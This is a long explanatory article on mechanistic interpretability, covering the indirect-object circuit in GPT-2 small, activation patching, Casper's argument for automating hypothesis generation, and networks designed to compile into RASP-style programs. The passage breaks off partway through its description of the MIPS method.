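# Designing neural networks for interpretability and automating the search for mechanistic hypotheses

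## What a mechanistic hypothesis is and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers write the code that trains a network, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out, so researchers try to recover it. They have mostly worked by hand, on small networks or narrow tasks. Two ideas for getting past that limit are to build networks whose computation is easier to understand and to have machines write the explanations. Both depend on knowing what counts as an explanation and what would show that one is wrong.

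### What a transformer computes

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. For each token in the text the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which at first holds only an encoding of the token and its position. Each of the twelve layers reads the stream and adds to it:

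new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last token into logits. Because layers add to the stream, an early component can write information there that a much later one reads.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, 144 in all. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position, and two more vectors, a key and a value, at that position and every earlier one. It then adds a share of each position's value to the current stream, and the share is larger the better that position's key matches the query, as measured by their dot product. Saying that a head "attends" to a position means only that the position's share is large. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes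 it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. "Component" means any of these parts, from a single weight to a whole layer, and a component's activation is its output on a given input.

A network's components come without labels, so researchers have to work out which features they represent. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this name has appeared before", often as a direction in its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review, collects evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot interpret a network just by listing one feature for each neuron.

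The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a network can fit three features into two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5, which the network can clip to zero. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, so the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. Neither neuron can be interpreted by itself, because each takes part in more than one feature. Sharkey and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis that may turn out to be useful without being correct.

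A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

### From a circuit to a hypothesis

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes in GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The paper proposes that the model finds the names that have occurred, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

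They assigned each step to particular attention heads. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and write into the stream that the name is repeated and where it appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of the name-mover heads so that those heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads attend to Mary instead and raise the logit for "Mary". The full circuit has 26 heads, including those in four supporting classes.

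A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a network compute what, and how they combine, that an intervention on the network could refute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by much the same conditions. It requires an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable.

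Several weaker claims resemble mechanistic hypotheses. A forecast that GPT-2 small will answer "Mary" can be exactly right without describing the mechanism, because a different procedure could give the same answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the network's activations, and its results are only correlational. If it can recover the repeated name from a middle layer, the information is present there, but the network may not use it. A list of the 26 heads, even with proof that the network fails at the task without them, leaves out what each head does.

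Because of that last gap, it helps to split the work into three steps. Localisation finds which components belong to the circuit, proposing produces a candidate account of what they do and how they fit together, and testing checks that account against the network. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish between decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions, and they point out that automatic circuit-finding programs find the relevant subgraph for a task but don't describe it. In practice, researchers repeat these steps. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They looked for heads that directly affected the output, guessed a role from what those heads attended to, designed an experiment to test the guess, and then looked for the heads feeding the ones they had just explained.

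### Ablation and patching

Nearly all of these experiments overwrite part of the network's activity and measure the effect on the output. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Zero is a poor choice because later components may rely on the signal's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and switched to averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated.

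Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt, overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this gives the experimenter control, because if the two prompts differ in only one respect, any change in the output must come from components that carry information about that difference.

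The indirect-object circuit supplies numbers. The measure is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, which averages about 3.56 in the untouched model. A difference of that size means that the model gives Mary roughly 35 times the probability of John (e^3.56 ≈ 35). Wang and colleagues overwrote the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs saved from altered sentences:

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
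|---|---|
| The original sentence | 3.55 |
| Different names in the same positions | 2.45 |
| Same names, with the first two swapped | −0.99 |
| Mary as the giver, John as the receiver | −3.16 |

New names lower the value by about 1.1 from the baseline of 3.55, and swapping positions lowers it by about 4.5, enough to make the model favour John. If all four values had stayed near 3.55, these heads would have looked irrelevant. So the heads mainly transmit where the repeated name stood before, and to a lesser degree which name it was, which an importance score would not show. The two effects are nearly additive. If the position signal is scored +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal +1 when intact, 0 when random and −1 when reversed, then 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fits all six combinations that Wang and colleagues tried, with an average error of 7% of the baseline.

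When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though by their account these heads write the answer. Other heads, which normally contribute little, had taken over, so the small drop doesn't show that name movers hardly matter.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with logic gates. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), breaking only one has no effect. If both are needed (an AND gate), breaking either one has an effect, but repairing only one in an already corrupted run does not. Experimenters therefore patch in both directions. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend finding a circuit by patching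 one component at a time between prompts that differ very little, then confirming it by replacing everything outside the circuit at once, across prompts that vary everything the hypothesis involves. Causal scrubbing is a well-known test of the second kind.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares metrics and ways of corrupting the input on models of up to six billion parameters, and reports that changing either one can lead to different interpretations of the same network.

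### How the indirect-object hypothesis held up

As a confirmatory test, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit and kept 87% of the logit difference. They also checked individual heads. When they simulated a name mover attending to a given name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance equally in both. It did for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the two scores differed by 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect, so the circuit is missing some relevant heads. The circuit also explains only attention heads and not MLPs,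 although the model cannot do the task with every MLP after the first layer knocked out.

Wang and colleagues call the 87% figure "faithfulness". Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call it behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the outputs agree. They set a higher standard for an explanation, that its intermediate steps match the network's own. The higher standard is the right one for a claim about mechanism, and recent work suggests that the two can differ greatly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the circuit separately on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and sentences it gets wrong. With averages as replacement values, the circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its mistakes. Restoring omitted heads at 63 selected positions raised the share of reproduced mistakes from about 14% to 75% on fresh sentences, with almost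 no loss on the correct ones. Much of what produces the errors therefore lies outside the circuit's 26 heads, and a test that counts only correct answers would hardly detect the omission.

The three-step account also makes a prediction about new sentences. Inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses makes both names occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves none to choose from. When Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did no harm. They counted this as a success for the hypothesis, but it is only a partial one, because the model still picked the right name about three times in four, which the three steps don't explain.

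Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined this discrepancy in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The isolated circuit should have failed on these sentences, but it outperformed the full model. On doubled names the circuit's logit difference was 2.72 and the full model's was 2.12. With a third "Mary" the gap widened, to 3.17 against 1.23. They traced this to the ablation, which cuts every path into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", and so marks John as the name to avoid whatever else the sentence contains. When they searched for circuits afresh on the new sentences, they recovered all the same heads and most of the same connections. Most of the heads also kept the roles that Wang and colleagues had given them, but the three-step procedure that those roles were supposed to form failed on these sentences.

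All of these sentences stay close to the original fifteen templates, in which two people appear and one of them is named again. In these sentences, the name that occurs once is always the indirect object, but this isn't true of English in general. For example, a prompt might say that Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and then end with "so Bob gives a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie are each named twice, so the three steps discard them and output Alice. The correct answer is Charlie, which is what GPT-2 small outputs.

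One sentence is enough to refute the claim that GPT-2 small uses this procedure to identify indirect objects in general. It doesn't refute the claim about the templates, and it would take further patching to determine whether the same heads arrive at "Charlie" in some other way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results apply to the distribution of prompts used to obtain them and may not hold for others. A mechanistic hypothesis therefore needs a stated range of inputs, and a hypothesis about a narrow range is easier to think of and to confirm.

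### Designing for interpretability

The work on GPT-2 small is post hoc, meaning that OpenAI trained the model in the ordinary way and researchers analyzed it afterwards. Builders of a network that is interpretable by design instead constrain it before or during training so that its computation is easier to understand. They might force its activations into a discrete code, route its decisions through concepts that people have named in advance, or hold most of its weights at zero (a weight-sparse network). Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to make activations directly interpretable have reduced performance, and that superposition has tended to return.

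The two approaches are easy to combine. Engineers can fine-tune an ordinary network under an interpretability constraint, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. Researchers can also ablate and patch a designed network as they would any other, and they will need to. A good design may give a network cleaner parts and a smaller circuit, but, as Sharkey and colleagues insist, a person or an automated system must still work out what each part does and check the answer.

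## The argument that proposing hypotheses is the bottleneck

The indirect-object hypothesis for GPT-2 small took several researchers to work out, and it covers 26 attention heads and one kind of sentence. In early 2023 Stephen Casper argued that the hard part of such work is coming up with the hypothesis, and that mechanistic interpretability will stay confined to small problems until machines can do it. Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the argument in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve posts on the Alignment Forum, which he also discussed with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023). It has six steps:

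1. Mechanistic interpretability consists of proposing hypotheses and testing them.
2. Testing is the easier half.
3. Proposing a hypothesis amounts to program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages.
4. These problems get much harder as programs grow, and the successes so far concern tasks whose program a person could easily write.
5. So mechanistic interpretability can scale only if machines propose the hypotheses.
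6. Networks that are interpretable by design should make this easier.

### Why testing might be the easier half

Consider a toy network that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and outputs how far apart they are. It has two neurons, each using the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

neuron 1 = ReLU(a − b)

neuron 2 = ReLU(b − a)

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2

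For a = 7 and b = 1, neuron 1 is 6, neuron 2 is 0, and the output is 6.

Suppose someone proposes that neuron 1 carries the amount by which a exceeds b. Causal scrubbing, the test that Casper had in mind, swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap is harmless. Here the hypothesis implies that neuron 1 has the same value for (7, 1) and (9, 3), so copying the value from the second run into the first should leave the output at 6, and it does. If neuron 1 instead depended only on a, copying its value from (7, 5) should also leave the output at 6. But that value is 2, and using it lowers the output to 2, so this second hypothesis is wrong. A computer could run thousands of these swaps without any insight into the network, but someone still has to think of the two hypotheses.

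Casper noted that causal scrubbing is only as good as the hypotheses it tests. If someone proposes that neuron 1 depends on a and b without saying how, causal scrubbing permits swaps only between identical inputs, so the hypothesis passes automatically. He thought loose hypotheses might still be good enough for some purposes, such as flagging inputs that a network processes unusually.

The indirect-object circuit gives some reason to doubt the second premise. Researchers could run the tests mechanically, but the circuit did well on some and badly on others. Casper himself suggested elsewhere in the sequence that a lack of good evaluation methods may be the biggest challenge in interpretability research. This is consistent with his calling testing "the easy part" if he meant that checking whether a network conforms to a given hypothesis is easy, but telling whether an interpretability tool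 is useful is harder. But then passing a test is a modest achievement.

Later writers also disagree about where the difficulty lies. The post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts progress on automated interpretability on the grounds that machines can verify the results. Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck had moved that year from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce.

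Dividing the work into proposing and testing also leaves out the step of decomposing the network into parts, which Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, treat separately. In the toy network, the two neurons are obviously the right parts. In GPT-2 small, superposition may spread one feature over many neurons. If it does, even a correct program can't be tested until someone specifies which directions in the activations correspond to its variables. A commenter on Casper's fifth post pointed to a framework by Geiger, Icard and Potts that makes this requirement explicit. In it, a simple program explains a network only if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

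### Three ways to look for a program

A mechanistic hypothesis can be a short program written in English, such as "Find the names, discard any that occur twice, output the one that remains." Casper inferred that searching for such hypotheses is a version of problems computer scientists have studied for decades. The toy function shows how this search differs from those problems.

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. The specification can be a description of the task, such as "the result is never negative, and it equals either a − b or b − a". A search would try candidate programs until it found one that met both conditions for all inputs, such as max(a, b) − min(a, b).

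Program induction searches for a program using only examples of inputs and outputs. Suppose the inputs (a, b) = (3, 5) give 2, (7, 1) gives 6 and (4, 4) gives 0. The candidate a − b fails on the first pair, while max(a, b) − min(a, b) fits all three. If every example had a at least as large as b, then a − b would fit too, and the search could return a program that is wrong for half of all inputs.

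Translation starts from the network's weights. A translator would write the toy network as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) and then, if it were capable enough, simplify this to |a − b|. The translator doesn't need examples or a description of the task.

For a mechanistic hypothesis, the starting point matters a great deal, because networks with different mechanisms can have identical outputs. Here is a second network, with a single neuron and a direct path that carries b − a to the output:

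output = (b − a) + 2 × ReLU(a − b)

For (7, 1) this gives −6 + 12 = 6, and the second network matches the first on all other inputs too. But if an experimenter sets ReLU(a − b) to zero, the first network outputs 0 for (7, 1) and the second outputs −6. Because their normal outputs are identical, no number of examples and no description of the task can distinguish the two networks. Synthesis and induction can therefore suggest how a network might compute its answers, but confirming that it does so requires examining its weights or intervening on it.

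One commenter accepted that interpretability might require program synthesis, induction or translation but thought this "far from obvious". They expected a deep understanding of small mechanisms to be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found that plausible but vague, and doubted that it would benefit safety in particular. He also wrote that safety researchers' failure to see the connection had led to much unproductive work on toy problems. When a reader pointed out that earlier posts had drawn a similar comparison, he replied that those posts offered analogies but no methods.

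The third premise correctly describes what a finished hypothesis looks like, but it is a less reliable guide to how hard the hypothesis is to find. Wang and colleagues could see inside the network, which gave them far more information than a list of inputs and answers, and they didn't search through possible programs. Some networks may also have no short program to find. If a network has memorised the capitals of two hundred countries, an accurate description of what it computes will include a table with two hundred rows, and better program synthesis won't shorten the table.

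### How fast the search grows

Casper's fourth premise starts from the fact that program synthesis and induction fail on large problems. A count of candidates shows why. Suppose that programs are arithmetic expressions built from four inputs (a, b, 0 and 1) and five operators (+, −, ×, max and min). An expression with n operators has n + 1 places for inputs, and the number of ways to bracket it is the nth Catalan number, Cₙ, which runs 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, 132. The number of expressions is then

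Cₙ × 5ⁿ × 4ⁿ⁺¹

A domain-specific language is a small programming language made for one kind of task. If the language has only the inputs a and b and the operators −, max and min, it has Cₙ × 3ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ expressions with n operators, where Cₙ is the nth Catalan number.

| Operators | Expressions in the larger language | Expressions in the smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 12 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 144 |
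| 3 | 160,000 | 2,160 |
| 4 | 8,960,000 | 36,288 |
| 5 | 537,600,000 | 653,184 |
| 6 | 33,792,000,000 | 12,317,184 |

The program max(a, b) − min(a, b) has three operators, so a search would find it quickly in either language. With eight operators, a computer that checked a million expressions per second would need about four and a half years to search the larger language and 80 minutes to search the smaller one. But no expression in the smaller language can multiply a by b, so anyone who restricts the language this way is assuming that the network doesn't use the omitted operations.

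These figures are for a blind search. Real synthesis programs skip expressions equivalent to ones they have already tried and use partial results to rule out whole families of candidates. These methods let them search for longer expressions, but the number of candidates still eventually becomes too large to search.

Translation avoids this kind of explosion because the weights already contain a complete program. Copying out GPT-2 small would give a perfectly accurate program, but it would contain more than 100 million numbers and explain nothing. The difficulty is finding a much shorter program that follows the same steps.

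Casper argued that translation is hard too, since even conversion between Python and Java was only partly automatic and relied on many handwritten rules, and language models had had limited success with it. His sources for this date from 1999 and 2020, and language models have become far better programmers since. Tan reports that models such as Claude and Gemini already carry out interpretability research when instructed to. A model that has read a lot of code can also guess a likely expression instead of trying expressions one after another. The evidence from Python and Java is therefore much weaker now. But Casper also pointed out that Python and Java are both discrete languages that people can read, while a network's weights are neither discrete nor readable, and this is still true.

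### Whether toy problems teach anything

For the rest of the fourth premise, Casper went through the field's best-known successes and found that each explained a simple task. Researchers had shown that an image network detects curves by first detecting edges, as one would expect. They had studied induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Casper compared this procedure to a machine with two states. Researchers had also studied indirect objects in restricted sentences and addition modulo a fixed number.

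Casper praised the studies of curve detection and modular addition for leaving little doubt about how those networks worked, but he complained that the tasks gave researchers an unrealistic advantage. Drawing on Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, he held that nobody should use deep learning for a problem if a person can easily write a program for it. People train neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program, and he expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to come from complicated mechanisms.

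He also suspected that researchers had chosen tasks because they were easy to explain. The papers didn't say how the researchers had picked their tasks, so readers couldn't tell how many others they had tried and dropped. In one exchange scasper asked why a study had looked at how a language model chooses between "a" and "an", rather than "this" and "that" or one of many other simple choices.

Modular addition is a worse example for Casper than it looks. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, which any programmer can do in one line. But the small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied did it differently. It represented numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometric identities such as

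cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

People who knew the one-line program would not have found this mechanism by thinking about the task. They had to look inside the network. So the ease of writing a program for a task doesn't show that the hypothesis about the network's mechanism was easy to find. But the example does support Casper's point about effort, since experts had to do a lot of work by hand to explain a one-layer network.

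A commenter objected that in many areas of science, solving toy problems has often led to theories that helped solve real ones. Casper replied that he thought toy problems in this field were fundamentally easier than real ones, so practising on them was like trying to advance program synthesis by having people write and study simple algorithms. He also thought that toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with other engineering methods, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

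The second answer is better because it is an empirical claim that new results could overturn, whereas the first assumes what is in dispute. Researchers can learn from a small problem which measurements to make or which units to look for, even if nobody reuses the particular program they found. The indirect-object work, for example, revealed backup heads that can hide the effect of an ablation, which matters for experiments on any network. Casper wanted exploratory work to take up less of the field's effort, not to stop, and he wanted researchers to be able to explain how it might lead to something practical.

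### How much of the work machines must do

Casper concluded from these premises that generating hypotheses automatically seemed to be the only hope for scaling mechanistic interpretability, and that it was the only kind of mechanistic work AI safety researchers should prioritise.

One commenter thought that "automating" set the bar slightly too high, given how useful human thought is. The commenter wanted to combine human labour with computation so that the labour needed grows more slowly than any positive power of the network's size (sub-polynomially), and suggested that it stay constant or grow logarithmically.

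Some invented numbers illustrate how much labour this would save. If a researcher needs an hour per attention head, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small take 144 hours, and a network with a hundred times as many heads takes 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. If the labour is instead ten hours times the base-2 logarithm of the number of heads, the smaller network takes about 72 hours and the larger one about 138. A small team could manage that, with people still making some of the decisions.

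Another commenter replied that full automation would give the fastest iteration, and that iteration matters more for progress than almost anything else. This is a good reason to want full automation, but it differs from Casper's argument from scale, which rules out only methods in which human work grows in proportion to the network's size. Faster iteration also leads to faster progress only if the tests reject wrong hypotheses. Otherwise, a system that proposes and checks a thousand hypotheses a day will accumulate wrong explanations faster than people can find the errors.

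The step from the fourth premise to the fifth has a deeper problem. If program synthesis scales badly, it scales badly for machines as well, so automatic methods could fail for the same reason human researchers do. Casper recognised this, writing that existing attempts to combine neural networks with symbolic programs had not yet scaled or been of much practical use, which he took as a sign of difficulties ahead. He concluded only that machines will have to propose most of the hypotheses if mechanistic interpretability is ever going to work on large networks. Whether they can is a separate question, which depends partly on how the network is designed.

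### Changing the network to make the search easier

Casper suggested that it might be possible to train networks that are interpretable by design and then translate them into programs in a domain-specific language. He gave few details, but the combination makes sense given the count above. Restricting the language greatly reduces the number of candidate programs, but it may exclude the one the network actually runs. Nobody knows beforehand whether an ordinary network's computation fits the smaller language, but engineers can guarantee that it does by building the network from that language's operations.

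Design could help translation too. A translator can describe a neuron with two terms if it has nonzero weights from only two of the hundred neurons before it. If all hundred weights are nonzero, the literal description has a hundred terms, and someone has to work out which matter and what they have in common. But training might not find a good solution under such constraints. The networks might perform worse, or still carry out a complicated computation that is hard to see because each part looks simple.

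In his eleventh post, Casper named three approaches that he thought might help automate proposing hypotheses: intrinsic interpretability tools, neurosymbolic techniques, and methods for distilling networks into simpler models.

Intrinsic interpretability tools make a network interpretable by design. One of them is lateral inhibition, in which a strong response from one neuron suppresses others in the same layer. Casper noted that safety researchers did surprisingly little work on such tools, and that they almost never conflict with post hoc methods. He saw easy opportunities in combining the two, for instance by training a modular network with lateral inhibition and adversarial training, then testing how much the usual post hoc tools could reveal about it.

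He was more critical of how researchers measured success. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had trained a language model with an activation function that makes neurons compete. To show that the model was more interpretable, they measured how easily people could think of a hypothesis about a neuron after looking at text that activated it. Casper called this evaluation by intuition. The results show that people found hypotheses more easily, but not whether those hypotheses were correct. A network could also make wrong hypotheses easier to think of.

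Neurosymbolic techniques combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Casper's examples included extracting decision trees from networks, turning networks into programs in domain-specific languages, and converting them into symbolic graphs meant to match their internal workings. He believed that some of this research, done outside the AI safety community, was making more progress on that community's goals than the community was.

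Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the network's outputs. It is probably the easiest of the three to automate and the least informative about mechanism. Distilling the toy network would produce a program that returns |a − b|, and so would distilling the second network, which works differently. Researchers therefore still have to test the candidate program against the original network, unless they are content to replace the network with it. Casper counted such a replacement as one of three ways to show that an interpretability tool has engineering value, along with predicting how a network will handle interesting inputs and controlling it by changing its parameters.

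He was wary of a fourth approach, pruning a network until only the components needed for a task remain. He regarded this as compression, because pruning can make even a network with random weights perform a task.

To encourage work on recovering programs, Casper set two challenges, one with a small image classifier and one with a one-layer transformer. He had used a program to label each network's training data, and entrants had to recover that program by mechanistic methods. He wanted more benchmarks in which researchers reconstruct the function that someone used to design or supervise a network. Their advantage is that the organiser knows the correct answer. But a network may learn a different program from the one that labelled its data, as happens with modular addition, so an entrant could recover the labelling program exactly and still be wrong about the mechanism.

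## Networks that can be translated into programs

Several research groups have tried Casper's idea of translating specially designed networks into programs, though only on small tasks. The strictest designs make every variable inside the network discrete and give it a name, so that the network has the same form as the output of a compiler that turns human-readable code into weights. If a trained network has this form, engineers can reverse the compilation and get code from its weights.

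Converting a network into a program would remove most of the work of proposing and testing hypotheses. The conversion follows fixed rules, so nobody has to think of a hypothesis or search for one. The program goes through the same steps as the network on every input, so it must describe the mechanism correctly. It also covers the whole network, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small covers only part of the model. But the approach works only if a network can learn something worthwhile in this form and people can understand the resulting program.

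### A programming language for transformers

Most of this research uses RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. A transformer can carry out all of its operations. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. The operation "select" compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and records which pairs match. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the matching positions, or copies the value if there is only one match. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does.

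Three lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
length = aggregate(select(token == end marker), positions)
target = length - positions
output = aggregate(select(position == target), tokens)
```

For the string "abc" with a marker at each end, the variables take these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | c | end |
| Length | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
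| Target | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | end | c | b | a | start |

A transformer can run this program with two layers and one head per layer. The first head finds the end marker and copies its position, the first MLP does the subtraction, and the second head fetches the token from the target position.

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a compiler that produces such transformers automatically. The compiler writes each select operation into the matrices of an attention head and turns functions with finitely many possible inputs into lookup tables. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks whose mechanism they knew in advance, so that researchers could check whether an interpretability method gives the right answer.

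A RASP program shows how a transformer could perform a task, but a transformer trained on that task may perform it differently. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and the patterns for string reversal matched only partly.

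### Training a network that is already a program

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrained a transformer so that any weights it can learn correspond to a program. In an ordinary transformer, all components add to the same residual stream, where their outputs can overlap. Friedman and colleagues gave each variable its own part of the stream. The variables are categorical. Each takes one of k values, stored as k numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The stream starts with two variables, the token and the position, and each attention head appends another. With two layers, one head per layer and k = 10, the stream ends up with four variables, or 40 numbers.

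Training determines which variables each head uses as its query, key and value, along with a table that pairs each possible query value with one key value. The head attends to the nearest position where the key matches the query, or to the first position if there is no match, and copies the value there. Attending to a single position is called hard attention. A second type of head counts matches. MLPs are lookup tables with two input variables.

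Gradient descent adjusts numbers by small amounts, so it can't choose between discrete options such as the token and the position. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each option. The network samples from these probabilities, and a setting called the temperature determines how much each sample blends the options. They lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training, so that each sample went from a blend to almost entirely one option. After training, they kept the most probable option for each choice and discarded the rest.

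This avoids an enormous search. A head that can read m variables has m³ × kᵏ possible settings, so the two heads in the example have 8 × 10¹⁰ and 27 × 10¹⁰ settings, which makes about 2 × 10²² combinations. Checking them all at a million per second would take nearly 700 million years. Friedman and colleagues trained models larger than this one in five to fifteen minutes each on one graphics card.

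They used the two-head network for a toy task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to give the number that followed the same letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The program below is a simplified version of the one that they extracted:

```python
def previous_position(q, k):    # q and k are positions
    if q == 2: return k == 1
    if q == 4: return k == 3
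    if q == 6: return k == 5
    if q == 8: return k == 7

def same_letter(q, k):          # q is a token, k is a value of "before"
    if q == "a": return k == "a"
    if q == "b": return k == "b"
    if q == "c": return k == "c"
    if q == "d": return k == "d"

before = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, previous_position), tokens)
answer = aggregate(select_closest(before, tokens, same_letter), tokens)
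```

The first head records which letter came before each number. The second head finds a number whose recorded letter matches the current letter, and copies that number. This is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers had found by hand in ordinary transformers. The program got every test example right.

### Longer programs and longer inputs

Friedman and colleagues then tried seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. The strings had at most eight tokens, or sixteen for the bracket tasks. Accuracy is the share of tokens the program gets right, and the line counts are for the best programs, with unneeded code removed automatically.

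| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0% | 160 |
| Count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 733 |

Accuracy is mostly high, but a 713-line program explains little when the task needs only three lines of RASP. Friedman and colleagues analyzed a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines and found a collection of heuristics. One head, for example, checks for a 1 when the program is filling the first places of the sorted string and for a 4 when it is filling later ones. If the head finds a 1, the program becomes more likely to output 1 in those first places. A reader can follow every line and still struggle to say why the program sorts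 correctly, or whether it always will.

The programs also did much worse on larger problems. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size from eight to sixteen, ordinary transformers lost accuracy too, but in the hardest setting their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher than that of the Transformer Programs.

A Transformer Program can represent the three-line solution to the reversal task, but with a vocabulary of sixteen tokens and strings of up to sixteen tokens, training from random starting values reached only about 24% accuracy. Friedman and colleagues then set parts of the network by hand to match the known solution and trained the rest. With both heads and the MLP's inputs set correctly, accuracy was 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. When they left the second head's choice of variables to training, accuracy fell to between 14%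 and 20%. The first head's matching table was less critical. When they trained it instead, two of three runs stayed above 80%.

So the network could represent the right program, but training usually didn't find it. In Casper's terms, the constraints turn the problem of understanding a program back into the problem of finding one. Gradient descent searches far better than enumeration, but it still fails to find programs that a first-year student could write.

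Friedman and colleagues also tested programs on real text. On a standard test of finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, their program scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that looks at each word separately. On four sentence-classification tasks, it did about as well as an ordinary transformer on three and slightly worse on one. The classification tasks are weak tests of whether programs can handle language, because a method that ignores word order came within 1.2 percentage points of the program on three of the four.

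The programs for text also show that naming a variable doesn't give it a meaning. A variable with a separate value for each of 10,000 words would be unwieldy, so Friedman and colleagues had the network learn to describe each word with a few variables of 32 values each. One value of one variable covers "at" and "In", and the program uses it as a sign that the next word is probably a place, but the same value also covers "Saturday" and "match". The compiler can label it "value 3 of variable 3", but a person has to work out what these words have in common, if anything. For this task, Friedman and colleagues recommended treating the program as a collection of individually interpretable features instead of a single algorithm.

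### Making a trained network discrete

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, let networks learn freely and made them discrete afterwards. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that they update after each item:

new state = f(old state, input)

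output = g(new state)

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It trains five networks of each size it tries, increasing the size until one makes no mistakes on the test data, then checks whether a smaller size also works.

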